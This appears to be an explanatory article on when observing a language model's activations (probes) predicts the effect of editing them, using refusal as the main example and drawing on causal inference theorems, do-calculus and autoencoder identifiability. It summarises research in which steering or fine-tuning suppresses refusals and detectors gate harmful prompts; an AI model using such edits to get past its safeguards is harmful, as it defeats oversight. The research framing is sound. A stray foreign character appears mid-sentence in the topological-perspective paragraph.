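# When observing an AI model's internals tells you what changing them will do

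## Observing a network and intervening on it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks, chiefly the large language models behind chat assistants. Researchers observe a network by running it, recording the intermediate numbers it computes, and looking for patterns in them. They intervene on it by overwriting some of those numbers during a run and comparing the new output with the original. Observing usually takes fewer resources than intervening, and researchers often use it to predict what an intervention would do.

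Refusal, when an assistant declines a request, is a convenient test case. Suppose a researcher can predict from a model's internal numbers whether it is about to refuse. Does it follow that editing those numbers would change whether it refuses?

### Reading a refusal off the activations

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that some part of the network computes for a given input. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and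 starts again. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how each layer turns input into output, stay the same.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations without changing the network. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests because of their emotional wording, uses a common method. It records the residual stream at the last position of each request, just before the model predicts the first token of its reply, and fits a separate logistic regression at each layer to tell refused requests from accepted ones. Each regression computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so its weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far the activation lies along that direction. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks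 a random refused request above a random accepted one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Such probes can work well. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. The model refused 147 of them, mostly with phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and answered 402 wrongly. A probe on the last layer separated the refusals from the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question's text and category, which is evidence that the activations held information beyond the question's wording. The model refused these questions because it lacked knowledge, not because they were harmful, but moving from reading activations to editing them raises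 the same difficulty in both cases.

Kazei then took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a multiple of a probe direction to the activation at the last position, once, before the first token of the reply. Adding a vector nearly as large as the activation made 97% of the replies open with refusal wording, and doubling the vector's size raised this to 100%. At either size, however, only 30% of the full replies were refusals. The rest began "As of..." and still gave an answer. A researcher who checked only the opening words would therefore overestimate how much the edit controls refusal.

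The gap between observing and intervening can be wider. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model about invented places and works ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and about real ones. Probes told the two sets apart with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on. Steering with the difference between the two sets' average activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Observing and intervening did agree in another case from the same model. A single direction separated replies wrapped in code formatting from replies without it, and adding that direction removed the formatting from every reply.

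### Seeing a value and setting it

Let h be the quantity that the probe reads and y the outcome, refusal or compliance. P(y|h) is the probability of refusal among runs in which h took a certain value without intervention. P(y|do(h)) is the probability of refusal when someone sets h to that value from outside and lets the rest of the computation run. Statisticians call the exact quantity that would answer a question its estimand. The probe's estimand is P(y|h), but anyone planning an edit needs P(y|do(h)).

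An invented case shows how far apart they can lie. Let half of all requests be harmful, and let a model refuse 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. At some layer, one coordinate h equals 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, but no later layer makes any use of it, and the decision to refuse travels through other coordinates. Then:

- P(refuse | h = 1) = 0.9 and P(refuse | h = 0) = 0.1, so h predicts refusal well.
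- P(refuse | do(h = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and P(refuse | do(h = 0)) is also 0.5, so setting h does nothing.

A second network could have the same behaviour, but with later layers that use only h to determine whether the model refuses. Setting h to 1 in that network produces refusals 90% of the time. A probe on h would give the same results in both networks. A quantity is identifiable when the available evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it, so P(y|do(h)) is not identifiable from the probe's data.

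Harmfulness is a confounder in the first network, a common cause that makes two quantities correlate although neither affects the other. Real models have a similar structure. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. They also report that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. According to *HARC* (2026), a paper that trains models to couple the two, researchers extract the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a later position. Someone who fits a "refusal" probe to ordinary harmful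 and harmless requests may therefore have built a harmfulness detector, and could not detect the mistake from the probe's score alone.

Confounding can occur in a model even though every step of its computation is known, because a probe or edit concerns only one direction, often at one position, while the prompt determines everything else. If h were instead the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token position, the later layers would have no other input. Restoring a complete state that the model had once produced would then restore the same next-token probabilities, so observing h and setting it would give the same result. An edit can also create a combination of values that no prompt produces, and past observations give no information about the effects of such a combination. The size of an edit can matter apart from its direction. In Kazei's control runs, adding random directions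 at moderate sizes did not affect refusals, but one of them disrupted some refusals once the added vector was longer than the activation itself.

### Pearl's three levels of causal question

The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association ("What does a symptom tell me about a disease?"), intervention ("What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?") and counterfactual ("Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"). Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. Passive observation alone therefore cannot establish the effect of an intervention, in Pearl's words, "regardless of how big the data". In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability,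 using refusal as their example. In a pilot annotation of 50 papers, they found that roughly half the claims could be interpreted more strongly than the evidence supports.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive answer licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable here: a probe can predict it from this layer | This layer computes refusal, or the model uses what the probe reads |
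| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | This edit changes refusal under the conditions of the test | This is the one refusal mechanism, or the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activation would have produced a refusal? | This edit would have produced a refusal in this run | The same edit would do so on other prompts |

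The second and third levels are easy to confuse, because both involve an edit. An intervention result is a statement about rates over many runs. A counterfactual concerns one run that has already happened, and to answer it a researcher has to hold fixed whatever else shaped that run. In a chat model this includes luck, since the model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the luck explicit. They add an independent random number U(w), drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel, to the score of every candidate token w, and choose the token with the highest total:

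next token = argmax over w of [score(w) + U(w)]

Text generation can be treated as a fixed calculation on random numbers, with exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Given a text that the model has already written, researchers can infer random numbers that could have produced it, edit the model, and generate again with the same numbers. Any difference between the two texts then comes from the edit. The method depends on an assumption about how chance enters the generation process, because two causal models can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals.

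Kazei's model always took the highest-scoring token, so rerunning the same prompt with an edit shows what that edit would have changed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, argue that anyone who has a system's mechanisms can compute any causal quantity by simulating them. A network's code and weights are its mechanisms, so its owner is better placed than an epidemiologist to answer causal questions. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that counterfactual claims about models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two views are compatible if those claims are about concepts. A computer can rerun a model with 2,048 specific numbers changed, but it can't test what the model would have done had it thought the request harmful until someone has shown which numbers amount to that thought.

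### Three things that "intervention" can mean

Joshi and colleagues write do(h) for a change to activations, do(θ) for a change to weights and do(x) for a change to the input. All three are interventions in Pearl's sense, and "changing the model" in a safety claim may refer to any of them.

Edits to activations last only as long as the run. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network computed on another input, for example by replacing the state from an accepted request with the state from a refused one. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, as Kazei did and as Arditi and colleagues did in the study that found a refusal direction. A change to the weights affects every later prompt. Engineers sometimes edit particular weights, but far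 more often they train the model further, which adjusts many weights at once to meet an objective rather than to change a chosen activation. Changes to the input range from rewording one prompt to releasing the model to a new population of users.

Results for one kind of change often don't hold for another. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to accept harmful instructions, and found that the models' internal reading of harmfulness barely changed. Before fine-tuning, a high reading went with refusal. Fine-tuning changed that link, so a high reading no longer predicted refusal.

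A model's written reasoning can also counteract a change to its activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using 100 harmful instructions that the models refused every time. Steering worked less well when the researchers kept the original reasoning than when they let the model write it afresh under the edit. To measure the influence of the text alone, they also gave the unsteered model reasoning that a steered model had written, which leaned towards compliance. They concluded that the written reasoning and the residual stream jointly produce the refusal. But in Kazei's simpler setting, changing the text had the same effect as pushing on the activations. Forcing the opening words of a refusal into the reply, without editing any activations, also led to full refusals about one time in three.

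The same kind of edit may work on some prompts or models but not on others. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to induce and suppress the refusals that safety training produces, but that five directions together failed to control refusals in general settings. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions generally raised refusal on requests that models would otherwise accept, strongly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and less in Gemma models. Edits can also change outputs they weren't meant to affect. Ravfogel and colleagues compared original texts with their counterfactual versions and found that steering, edits to stored facts and instruction training all had side effects. For instance, an intervention on gender altered completions unrelated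 to gender.

### Why researchers still rely on observation

Observation is useful even to someone who can edit any part of a network and rerun it, partly because testing edits takes so much work. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventional evidence requires many experiments and, often, human judgement of the outputs. Recording the activations for all 784 of Kazei's questions takes 784 runs. Changing each of the 2,048 numbers at the last position of each of the 28 layers, one at a time, would take 57,344 runs per question, or about 45 million in all, and that covers only one size of edit and no combinations. Experimenters therefore use observation to choose which few edits to try.

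Many people with a stake in a model cannot edit it. A customer or an academic who uses it through a service that returns only text has no access to its activations. An outside reviewer may receive a developer's recordings or probe scores but be unable to run a modified model, and so has to judge claims about interventions from those observations.

A monitor has to assess each request as it arrives, while the user waits. Testing what an edit would have done means running the request again or sending the user an altered reply. For some purposes, reading the activations is enough. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared two defences that shared one detector of harmful prompts. When the detector flagged a prompt, one defence amplified the model's refusal direction and the other returned a canned refusal. Both let the same share of attacks through. On a set of harmless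 prompts that the detector often flagged by mistake, the canned reply led to refusals in 47.5% of cases and the activation edit in 46.3%. The edit added almost nothing because the detector had already selected which prompts to refuse, and the canned reply did not depend on what the activations cause.

Future training is the hardest intervention to predict. A developer may want to know whether a model that now refuses dangerous requests will still refuse them after another round of training, on data not yet collected and with an objective not yet settled. Nobody can carry out that change to the weights in advance. A developer can run a trial on a copy of the model, but the trial's data and objective may differ from the eventual ones. The forecast has to start from what the present model does and contains, and from assumptions about what training will leave unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins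 (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the study of interventions in general as "requiring assumptions that extend beyond those needed for purely associational analysis", and for future training there is no experiment to check those assumptions against.

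## What causal inference proves about predicting the effects of interventions

The two invented refusal networks produced identical probe data, even though one used the coordinate h and the other ignored it. This example illustrates a general theorem in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with interventions. Causal inference also has formulas that predict an intervention's effects from observations alone when certain assumptions hold. Neural networks satisfy one of the usual assumptions far better than patients or economies do, but they violate another almost completely.

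### The causal hierarchy theorem

A structural causal model describes a system by its mechanisms. Background variables take random values from outside the system, and each internal variable has a function that computes its value from background variables and other internal variables. The intervention do(X = x) replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions alone. A complete model determines the answers to questions at all three of Pearl's levels.

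Bareinboim and colleagues asked whether the answers at one level ever determine those at the next. They say the levels collapse when every model that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. They proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that this almost never happens, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the models with the same variables has zero probability of being one in which the levels collapse. One exception is a model in which a fair coin sets X and Y copies X. Observations and experiments together then settle every counterfactual about the two variables.

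*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states in a separate proposition that for every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about an intervention. This result has no exceptions, while the similar result about predicting counterfactuals from interventions holds only for almost all models. The方 difference matters for neural networks because training does not draw them from a smooth distribution, so a result with exceptions might not cover them, whereas this one rules out predicting the effects of every edit to a network from recordings alone.

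The proof builds a rival model that matches the observations but gives a different result under intervention. Where variables correlate, a hidden common cause can produce the whole correlation without any of them affecting another. Where they don't correlate, the rival can contain an effect that doesn't appear in the observations. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, treatment and recovery are independent, and each has probability 1/2. In the rival model, both depend on two hidden fair coins, U1 and U2. A patient gets the treatment when the coins match. The patient recovers if U1 = 1, and also if U1 = 0, U2 = 1 and the patient has had the treatment. That last case never occurs without intervention, because patients whose coins differ don't get the treatment. Both models give every combination of treatment and recovery a probability of 1/4. Treating everyone leaves the recovery rate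 at 1/2 in the original model but raises it to 3/4 in the rival. A researcher who finds no correlation between an activation and an output therefore can't conclude that editing the activation would do nothing.

A more powerful learning method does not make observational data sufficient to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) constructs four causal models whose mechanisms are neural networks. All four reproduce the same table of probabilities for two variables, even though one reverses the direction of causation.

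The theorem concerns data without further assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference consists of finding plausible assumptions that are strong enough to let researchers predict the effects of interventions from observational data.

### Adjustment and the do-calculus

Those assumptions usually take the form of a causal diagram, which has an arrow from A to B whenever B's function takes A as an input. The missing arrows carry the information, since each one rules out a direct effect. If the diagram contains every common cause and researchers have recorded all its variables, they can compute the effect of any intervention from observational data. For the effect of X on Y, the calculation is the back-door adjustment formula:

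P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The formula splits the data into groups by the value of Z, takes the observed relation between X and Y within each group, and averages the groups by how common they are overall. Ordinary conditioning, P(y | x), instead weights the groups by how common they are among the cases where X = x. The formula holds under three conditions:

- X does not affect anything in Z.
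- Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Such a path is a back door, through which a common cause can make X and Y correlate.
- Every value x occurs in every group z. This is positivity.

Skipping the adjustment can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, because doctors tend to prescribe it for a symptom that appears only in patients with natural resistance to the disease. Survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did.

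Adjustment needs recorded variables that block the back doors. The do-calculus, a set of three rewriting rules that Pearl published in 1995, can sometimes manage without them. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, restate the rules. In simplified form, with W standing for whatever else the researcher conditions on:

1. Drop an observation: P(y | z, w) = P(y | w), if W blocks every path between Z and Y.
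2. Exchange an action for an observation: P(y | do(z), w) = P(y | z, w), if W blocks every path between Z and Y in the diagram without the arrows out of Z.
3. Drop an action: P(y | do(z), w) = P(y | w), if W blocks every path between Z and Y in the diagram without the arrows into Z. (The arrows stay for any part of Z that affects W.)

Conditioning on a variable blocks a path if the variable is an intermediate step or a common cause on that path, and opens the path if the variable is a common effect. Suppose a hidden factor influences both X and Y, but X affects Y only through a recorded variable M that the hidden factor doesn't influence. No recorded variable blocks the back-door path through the hidden factor, but the rules of do-calculus still give a formula for the effect of X on Y from the recorded data, by combining the effect of X on M with the effect of M on Y.

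The rules are complete for a known diagram and full observational data, meaning that they can derive a formula for any effect that the diagram and data determine. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* also characterises the effects that no method can compute from such data. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash proved that the rules are not complete for arbitrary mixtures of data. In their example, three tables, each covering two of four variables, together determine the joint distribution of a pair that no single table covers, but the rules cannot derive it. Interpretability researchers usually have a mixture too, of recordings and a few edits, so their evidence may determine a prediction even when the rules fail to produce one.

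### A coin and its copy

Let C be a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1. Let H equal C in 90% of runs and the opposite value in the rest, and let the output Y always equal C. C could be a fact about the prompt, H an activation that tracks it, and Y the model's reply. Among the runs with H = 1, C is 1 in 90%, so P(Y=1 | H=1) = 0.9. Setting H to 1 from outside does not change C or Y, so P(Y=1 | do(H=1)) = 0.5.

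The do-calculus recovers the 0.5 from recordings, even for someone who doesn't know whether H affects Y. Splitting by the coin gives

P(Y=1 | do(H=1)) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | do(H=1), C=c) · P(C=c | do(H=1))

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(Y=1 | H=1, C=c), because C blocks the only back-door path. Rule 3 turns the second into P(C=c), because H does not affect the coin. This gives the adjustment formula, which evaluates to 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The zero comes from the 5% of runs in which H was 1 and the coin was 0. Y was 0 in all of them, which is the evidence that Y follows the coin.

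If H always copies C, every run has either C = H = Y = 0 or C = H = Y = 1, and a network that computes Y = H produces the same recordings as one that computes Y = C. The formula uses P(Y=1 | H=1, C=0), but no run has H = 1 and C = 0, so that frequency is zero divided by zero.

| | H copies C in 90% of runs, Y = C | H always copies C, Y = C | H always copies C, Y = H |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 \| H=1) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
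| P(Y=1 \| do(H=1)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adjustment for C | 0.5 | undefined | undefined |

The recordings still rule out any answer below 0.5, because H is already 1 in half of all runs, and in those runs setting it to 1 changes nothing and Y is 1. The recordings don't show what Y would be in the other half, so the answer could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Near-perfect copying causes a milder version of this problem. If H matched C in 99.9% of runs, only one run in 2,000 would combine H = 1 with C = 0, so 10,000 recordings would contain about five informative ones.

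Even when every variable in a causal diagram is recorded, the data may not determine the effect of changing one of them. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) discusses a three-variable diagram in which the effect of X on Y is not identifiable without a positivity condition. Adjusting for Z works if every value of X can occur at every value of Z. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows that when positivity fails, standard algorithms can return a formula for an effect that the data do not determine. In its example, two variables, X1 and X2, always take the same value. Two models agree on every observation, but when someone sets X1 to 0 and X2 to 1, one model gives an outcome a probability of 4/9 and the other gives the same outcome 5/9. The algorithms fail because do-calculus derivations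 implicitly cancel a probability from both sides of an equation, which is invalid if that probability is zero, according to *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023). Several sufficient positivity conditions exist, but which ones are necessary is still an open problem, according to *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026).

### Inside a neural network

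Several papers treat a network as a structural causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) takes the network's compute graph to be its causal graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds that the network is deterministic, so the input and the intervention together fix every activation and the output. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) explains that the input is the causal model's background variable and the weights determine its functions. Researchers know the wiring and can record every activation, so hidden common causes, the main worry in medicine, are not the obstacle to inferring one neuron's effect on another.

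Neural networks violate positivity, though this is derived from the theorems above and is not a finding of those papers. A neuron's inputs determine its value, so only one value is possible given those inputs. This violates even the relaxed condition that Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues attribute to Shpitser and Pearl, which requires every value of X to be possible given X's recorded parents. Chen and Darwiche note that, in general, positivity conditions can contradict the assumption that some variables are functions of others. In a network, every variable except the input is such a function.

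A researcher could adjust for less than a neuron's full inputs. In a simple layered network, adjusting for the other neurons in the same layer blocks every back-door path, and the neuron may still vary while they stay constant. But this doesn't work for every intervention in Bleher's test case, a tiny hand-built network that sorts points in a plane into four quadrants. One first-layer neuron detects x > 0 and another detects x < 0. No point activates both, so no amount of recording can show what switching both on would do.

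Bleher calls the set of activation vectors that some input can produce the neural manifold, and observes that setting activations directly to zero leaves it. He instead suppresses neurons gradually by changing the input, so the network can reach every state along the way. But the other neurons also respond to the new input, so this method doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing the chosen neurons. This shows in his quadrant network, where the strongest links between first-layer detectors and the later neuron for a quadrant run in both directions. Overwriting a later neuron cannot change an earlier one, so the backward links must describe what changes together when the input changes and don't predict the effect of an edit.

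Activations are also continuous, and *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) points out that an identification result for continuous variables can hold for almost all values without holding for every value. Such a result may therefore not cover an ablation that sets a neuron to exactly zero.

A network's wiring diagram is little help in predicting what an intervention will do, because almost everything in the network connects to everything later. Bleher remarks that interventions on single neurons would just reproduce the architecture. From the missing arrows in a transformer language model's diagram, we can conclude, for example, that an edit at layer 20 leaves layer 10 unchanged within the same step, or that an edit at one token leaves earlier tokens unchanged, but we can't tell from them which of a thousand later neurons matters for refusal.

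Positivity does hold for one step of text generation, the random draw of each token, because the standard formula gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Given the text so far, chance alone determines which token comes next. Replies that happen to open with a refusal phrase therefore show what forcing that phrase would do on the same prompt. The argument fails for tokens the system discards as too unlikely, and for models that always take the highest-scoring token, as Kazei's did.

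The hierarchy theorem applies to someone who has data but not the mechanisms. In interpretability, that means anyone working only with recordings, including a researcher who has the weights but fits a probe without using them. These limits don't apply to someone who can run the edit on the network itself. In the coin example, reading the line of code that computes Y shows what an intervention would do. For a real network, running the edit leaves uncertainty only about prompts nobody has tried.

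Some problems remain even with access to the weights, because a concept such as honesty is not a node in the diagram, and two activation vectors that both count as honest may have different effects. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) treats high-level variables as functions of low-level ones and proves a version of the hierarchy theorem for them. A high-level description that matches the system's observations is almost never guaranteed to match how the system responds to interventions.

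*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) proves that if two detailed outcomes are equally probable when a cause is observed, they are also equally probable when someone sets that cause, except in a set of cases with measure zero. Observation can therefore narrow the candidates for a high-level variable. However, the proof lets the probabilities vary freely, and in a network many of them are exactly 0 or 1, so the result may not apply there.

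Positivity can also fail for concepts themselves. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns concepts from these changes can't separate the two. Even with richer data, more than one internal variable may fit the same evidence.

### Rules from brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, with less access to the mechanism. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) asked what encoding and decoding models can show about causes. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a feature of brain activity is relevant in encoding if it varies with the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity, as a probe does from a model's activations, and a feature is relevant in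 decoding if removing it makes the best possible prediction worse.

The conclusions depend on whether the condition is a stimulus or a response. A stimulus comes before the brain activity and experimenters can assign it at random, while a response comes after the brain activity.

| Finding about a feature | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant in encoding | An effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
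| Irrelevant in encoding | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Relevant in decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Irrelevant in decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Relevant in both | An effect | Inconclusive |
| Relevant in encoding only | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Relevant in decoding only | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| Relevant in neither | Not an effect, gives no context | Not a cause, gives no context |

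Whether an effect counts as direct or indirect depends on which features the researchers measured. Two small diagrams show why decoding alone can't establish whether a stimulus affects a feature. If the stimulus and an unrelated brain rhythm both affect feature A, a decoder can use the rhythm to subtract its contribution to A, so the rhythm helps with decoding even though the stimulus has no effect on it. If instead the stimulus affects A and A affects B, the stimulus affects B through A, but B adds nothing for a decoder that already has A. Earlier work found that a linear decoder can give a large weight to a feature that doesn't carry the signal, and the rules extend this finding to nonlinear decoders.

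Weichwald and colleagues used both models on scalp recordings from 18 people instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that the instruction directly affected rhythms over sensorimotor areas, visual areas, or both, but affected activity in the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex only through other cortical processes. An encoding model alone could not have distinguished the direct effects from the indirect ones.

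In a language model, the harmfulness of a prompt corresponds to a stimulus and refusal to a response. A refusal probe is therefore a decoding model for a response. On its own, it is inconclusive, and so is a difference in average activations between refused and accepted requests. Negative results like these also apply to networks, because each is proved by a single counterexample that a network can implement.

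The first two entries for a stimulus also transfer, provided the researcher assigns the stimulus at random. Collections of harmful and harmless prompts usually also differ in topic, length and style. Something in the prompts causes the difference in activations, but showing that it is harmfulness requires prompts that differ only in harmfulness.

Several of the remaining rules depend on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. Deterministic networks violate it, as the coin example shows. Let H always copy C, and let the output be Y = H. H varies with Y, so it is relevant in encoding. A decoder loses no accuracy without H, because C holds the same information, so H is irrelevant in decoding. The rule for responses therefore classifies H as "not a direct cause", although H is the only direct cause of Y. The rule that a feature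 irrelevant in encoding is not a cause also fails, in the model where treatment and recovery were independent although the treatment worked. Weichwald and colleagues state the faithfulness assumption, but these two failures are derived here and are not among their results. When a network stores the same information in many places, a probe that loses no accuracy without a component is weak evidence that later layers ignore that component.

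### Carrying a measured effect to new inputs

Once a researcher has made an edit and measured its effect, the remaining question is whether the effect holds on other inputs. Pearl (2014), in *The Science of Cause and Effect*, lists this problem as transportability, or external validity, and Joshi and colleagues name it as the theory that interpretability needs for deciding when findings carry over. In its simplest form, the standard result resembles adjustment. With P for the tested population and P* for the new one,

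P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The experiment gives the effect within each group z, and observing the new population gives the size of each group. The formula works only if the intervention doesn't change Z, the effect within each group is the same in both populations, and every group in the new population also appears in the experiment.

Suppose a steering edit raises refusal of harmful requests by 60 percentage points in English and by 10 points in other languages. On a test set that is 90% English, the average effect is 55 points. Among users who write 30% of their requests in English, it is 25 points. A researcher who had measured the effects separately by language could have predicted this drop without running the edit on new requests, but the overall average alone would not have been enough.

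A network with fixed weights simplifies this in one respect, because a given edit has the same effect on a given prompt wherever the prompt comes from. Two populations can therefore differ only in their mix of prompts. Grouping by the exact prompt would satisfy the equal-effects condition, but most prompts in deployment never appeared in the test. Researchers have to use coarser groups, such as language or type of request, and assume that the effect is stable within each. A new kind of jailbreak may not belong to any tested group, and the formula then has an undefined term, as adjustment did for the coin.

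Further training changes the functions themselves. For example, Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning altered the link between a model's internal representation of harmfulness and its refusals. Reweighting the old measurements could not have predicted this, because the fine-tuning changed the model rather than the prompts.

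## Whether the evidence fixes one internal variable or one circuit

Adjustment and transport both predict the effect of changing a variable that someone has already chosen, such as a coordinate h. A neural network comes with neurons and weights but no list of the concepts it uses, so researchers fit a second model to its activations, or search its connections, and treat what they find as the variables. Adding a given vector to the residual stream has the same effect whatever coordinates a researcher uses to describe it. But when several sets of variables fit the evidence equally well, researchers can't tell from it which vector to add to change a particular concept, or which neurons carry out a particular step.

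### Hidden coordinates and reconstruction error

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of observations. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The probability depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can show which of the two settings the program used. Settings with the same ratio form an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

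Autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. An autoencoder is a pair of functions: an encoder r turns an activation a into hidden coordinates r(a), and a decoder q turns those coordinates back into an estimate of a. Training minimises the average of ‖a − q(r(a))‖², the squared reconstruction error. Joshi and colleagues point out that this error cannot determine the coordinates. Take any invertible function g, use g(r(a)) as the new coordinates, and let the new decoder undo g before it applies q:

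q(g⁻¹(g(r(a)))) = q(r(a))

The reconstruction is the same for every activation, so the error is the same too, however much data the researcher collects.

Suppose one autoencoder has a coordinate u for speech and a coordinate v for music. A second autoencoder with coordinates s = u + v and d = u − v reconstructs equally well, since u = (s + d)/2 and v = (s − d)/2. Raising u by 2 adds only speech, but raising s by 2 while holding d fixed adds 1 to both u and v. A researcher who labelled s "speech" after looking at a few examples, then raised it to add speech, would also add music and couldn't detect the mistake from the reconstruction error.

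Statisticians first met this problem in factor analysis, which explains data as a linear mixture of hidden factors. If the factors are independent and Gaussian, their scatter plot looks the same from every angle, so rotating them and adjusting the mixture to compensate leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Independent factors that aren't Gaussian lack this symmetry, so independent component analysis can recover them, apart from their order and scale.

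That remedy fails once the mixing can be nonlinear. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that if nothing restricts the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, and the two together determine the person's weight. Height can therefore pass as one of the independent hidden sources behind height and weight data. Weight can pass equally well, with the other source being the person's height percentile among people of the same weight.

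*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the point to machine learning methods that try to give each underlying factor its own coordinate. It proved that methods cannot do this from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. In the paper's experiments, identifying the models that had separated the factors well also seemed to require some labels.

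Causal representation learning is the field that studies what has to be added to make hidden causal variables recoverable. Several additions work:

- A restriction on the mixing. If it is linear and the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis applies.
- Order in time. If the observations form a time series, the way each hidden variable depends on its own past can separate it from the others, even with nonlinear mixing.
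- An extra observed variable, such as a class label. The hidden variables have to be independent of one another once the label is known, and their distributions have to change enough from label to label.
- Changes to the hidden variables themselves, from interventions or from paired examples. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which use pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. With enough variety among the pairs, the method recovers the varying concepts up to order and scale.

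Each guarantee holds only if its assumption is true, and researchers can't detect a violation from the training loss. For the paired method, a researcher has to check the texts to confirm that concepts such as sentiment and topic sometimes change separately.

### What a sparse autoencoder's loss can show

Researchers who look for concepts in language models rely mostly on a different assumption, sparsity. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, known as a latent, has a direction and a rule for how strongly it is active on a given input. For an activation x, the encoder computes the strengths f(x), most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

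‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

where S measures how far the code is from sparse, often by adding up the strengths, and λ sets how much that matters. The motive is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, each as its own direction, with only a few present at a time.

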